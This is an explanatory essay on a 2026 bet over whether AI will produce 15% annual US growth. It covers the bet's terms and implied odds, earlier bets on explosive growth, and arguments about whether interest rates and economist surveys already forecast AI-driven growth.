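The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The stakes rise with consumer prices until the bet is settled. The population figure includes only people, even if official statistics later count AI systems. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the Bureau of Economic Analysis's third estimate.

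They added the peak rule on the second day of negotiation so that a recovery from a recession would not count. During the pandemic, US output fell about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. A year later it was about 12% above that low point but only about 2% above its level at the end of 2019, and slightly less per person. The rebound would have missed the bet's 15% threshold with or without the peak rule, but without it the shortfall would have been only 3 points. A somewhat deeper slump followed by a full recovery within a year would have met the threshold, because output that falls by a little over 13% has to grow 15% to return to its earlier level.

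The rule also makes the bet harder for the fast-growth side to win if a genuine boom follows a recession. If output falls from 100 to 95 and then grows 20% in a year, it reaches 114, and the fast-growth side still loses.

Growth could be rapid and still fall short of the 15% threshold. If output per person grew by 8% a year from 2027 to 2033, it would rise by about 70%, and Moll would still win. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario is borderline. Growth in total output reaches 15% in that scenario, but with a slowly growing population, growth per person would be slightly lower, perhaps inside the range where the parties wait for the third estimate.

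### What the 20% means

The fast-growth side put up $60,000 in total and the other side $240,000, so the odds imply a 60 / (60 + 240) = 20% probability that the fast-growth side wins. At that probability, neither side would expect to gain. If the true chance is 40%, the fast-growth side can expect to gain 0.4 × $240,000 − 0.6 × $60,000 = $60,000. If it is 5%, the other side can expect to gain $45,000.

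Both sides found odds of 20% attractive, presumably because MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen think the chance is higher and Moll and Ho think it is lower. The figure does not show how far either side's estimate is from 20%, and it is not an average of expert opinion. Five people agreed on it over two days, whereas a market price comes from many traders who can keep buying and selling as new information arrives. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the disagreement as genuine and sides with Moll.

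Converting 4:1 odds into a 20% probability also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. If a bettor expects to be twice as rich in a world of explosive growth, and a dollar is then worth half as much to them, winning four dollars would be worth only two. A selfish bettor on the fast-growth side would therefore want a probability of at least one in three before accepting 4:1. A selfish bettor on the other side could accept even if they thought the probability of explosive growth was somewhat above 20%, because the dollars they lost would be worth less to them. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on reducing risks from AI or other existential risks, so his reasons may be different.

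A 20% chance over a little more than seven years is about 3% a year. Two older bets had the same 4:1 odds but a much later deadline. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders, and then Caplan, that gross world product would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in some year before 2043. Barnett staked $1,000 against Sanders's $4,000 and $500 against Caplan's $2,000. He would also win the bet with Sanders if world energy use passed the same 130% threshold. Over nearly twenty years, a 20% chance is only about 1.1% a year.

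Both older bets already had a peak rule and also dealt with the falling value of money. The stakes are in shares of an American stock index at July 2023 prices, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be a trivial sum if Barnett was right.

Barnett argues that an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Caplan replies that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that political ones, such as waiting a decade for building permits, are the hardest to overcome. He asks how world output could more than double in a year under such rules. The bet requires growth of only a little over 30%, far less than the doubling Caplan questions. A commenter suggested that countries that kept such rules could be outcompeted by others.

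### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that investors already make an implicit forecast of AI-driven growth. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and EMH for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all public information.) They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

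r = ρ + σ × g

Here g is the expected growth rate, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it. σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Interest rates would rise because people save less when they expect to be much richer soon. Someone who consumes 100 this year and expects to consume 130 next year values an extra dollar next year at about 77 cents today (100/130). To lend a dollar, that person would want about $1.31 back next year, including 1% for the wait. The risk of human extinction from AI would also raise rates, since people have less reason to save for a future that may not come.

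Actual rates were far lower. The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4% in late 2021. Investors might expect transformative AI but be unsure when it will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also calculated rates for uncertain arrival dates. In their model, growth is 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, after which there is an 85% chance of 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of extinction.

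| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Changing the risk of extinction from 0% to 100% made little difference, because extinction and explosive growth both discourage saving. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly mispricing bonds. If markets were wrong, anyone who expected transformative AI soon could profit by betting on higher rates. For example, a fund of long-term bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by 3 percentage points.

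The argument is strong against the shortest timelines, because real rates had never passed 5% in the data, but much weaker against moderate probabilities of transformative AI. Assuming no transformative AI, the model predicts a 30-year rate of 2.8%, 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate at the time. That error is about as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the level of interest rates cannot be used to distinguish a 0% chance from a 20% chance.

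Real interest rates are also of little use for judging the August 2026 bet, because they are informative mainly about growth explosions that last. Suppose that investors gave a 20% chance to one year of 15% growth before 2034, followed by normal growth. People would be about 13% richer if that happened than if it didn't. By the same formula, this would raise the seven-year real rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, which nobody could separate from other influences.

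Economists could also object that the formula assumes everyone shares in the growth. Chow and colleagues answer that the wealthy have the most influence on interest rates, and that 30% growth across a whole economy would have to benefit most people. But workers who expected AI to lower their wages would have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario with full automation, wages fall by about 85%. The extra saving would weaken the signal, but probably not cancel it if investors expected 30% growth soon.

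Investors may also know nothing useful about when AI will transform the economy. Chow and colleagues point out that the shares of lithium producers rose 461% in 1954 after news of hydrogen bomb tests, before the public knew that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when this will happen with AI. Traders who expect AI to transform the economy soon also face a long wait, and may have to close their positions at a loss if interest rates fall first.

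The historical evidence for the formula is moderate. Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States and Britain, and over the next 10 in Australia and Canada. The data cover only 20 to 40 years, so each country has two to four separate ten-year periods, and the four countries' growth rates tend to move together. Taken literally, the pattern implied US growth of 2.6% a year for the ten years after 2022.

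By late 2026, long-term rates had risen but remained far below the levels that the shortest timelines imply. According to the 凤凰网 report, US mortgage rates were close to 7%. Mortgage rates are usually about 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the yield on ten-year government bonds. If investors expect inflation of about 2.5%, the real ten-year rate is roughly 2% to 3%, compared with 1.6% at the end of 2022. The rise is at most about one and a half points, and other causes could explain all of it. Most economists in the report expect the Federal Reserve to raise short-term rates two or three more times within four months to bring inflation down.

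AI may still be responsible for part of the rise in interest rates, because companies are borrowing and spending heavily on data centres. This raises demand for money whether or not growth follows, so higher rates could reflect an investment boom without any belief in explosive growth. Economists at Bank of America expect demand and wages to rise further if AI investment keeps growing at double-digit rates. If that investment collapses, they expect a higher risk of recession and cuts in interest rates.

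### Confidence in recent trends

Forecasters have often relied too much on recent growth, as the IMF did when it assumed that countries' growth rates would persist more than they usually do. The economists in the 2026 survey may have done something similar. Their forecasts are close to the recent average, many cited historical growth rates as a reason, and the survey page displayed past data prominently. Karger and colleagues say participants may have relied too heavily on those figures.

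But the IMF erred mostly by expecting unusually fast growth to last. American growth is already close to its long-run average, so regression to the mean also gives a forecast of around 2%. No rich economy is known to have grown 15% a year by adding capacity in all its industries. Without a specific reason to expect a change, a forecaster should give such growth a very low probability, and a median of 2.5% for 2025–29 is reasonable.

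Past growth is a poorer guide to the rapid scenario, which assumes that AI can do most of the work that people do, something that has never been true before. The median economist still gave only a 10% chance to growth above 7% a year in 2045–49. Growth models with this much automation predict anything from a few percent to an explosion, depending on bottlenecks that economists have not been able to measure well. Given that uncertainty, a range of 1% to 7% seems too narrow, even if 3.5% is a sensible middle.

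The forecasters' record on AI also suggests that the 12.6% and 14.0% chances of rapid AI progress may be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own predictions were too low, even though he had expected rapid progress.

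Correcting forecasts of AI progress would not change near-term growth forecasts much. If economists doubled the chance they give the rapid scenario to 28%, their median growth forecast for 2025–29 would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points, because they expect so little extra growth from it. Forecasters have already been wrong about AI progress, but errors about its effect on the economy would matter far more. They have had almost no chance to learn from mistakes of that second kind.

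The economists expect growth to average 2.0% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. GDP figures up to 2029 are unlikely to show which average is closer to actual growth, because with a volatility of 2 percentage points, it would take about nine years of data to tell them apart. A single year of 15% growth, however, would be obvious as soon as it appeared in the statistics.
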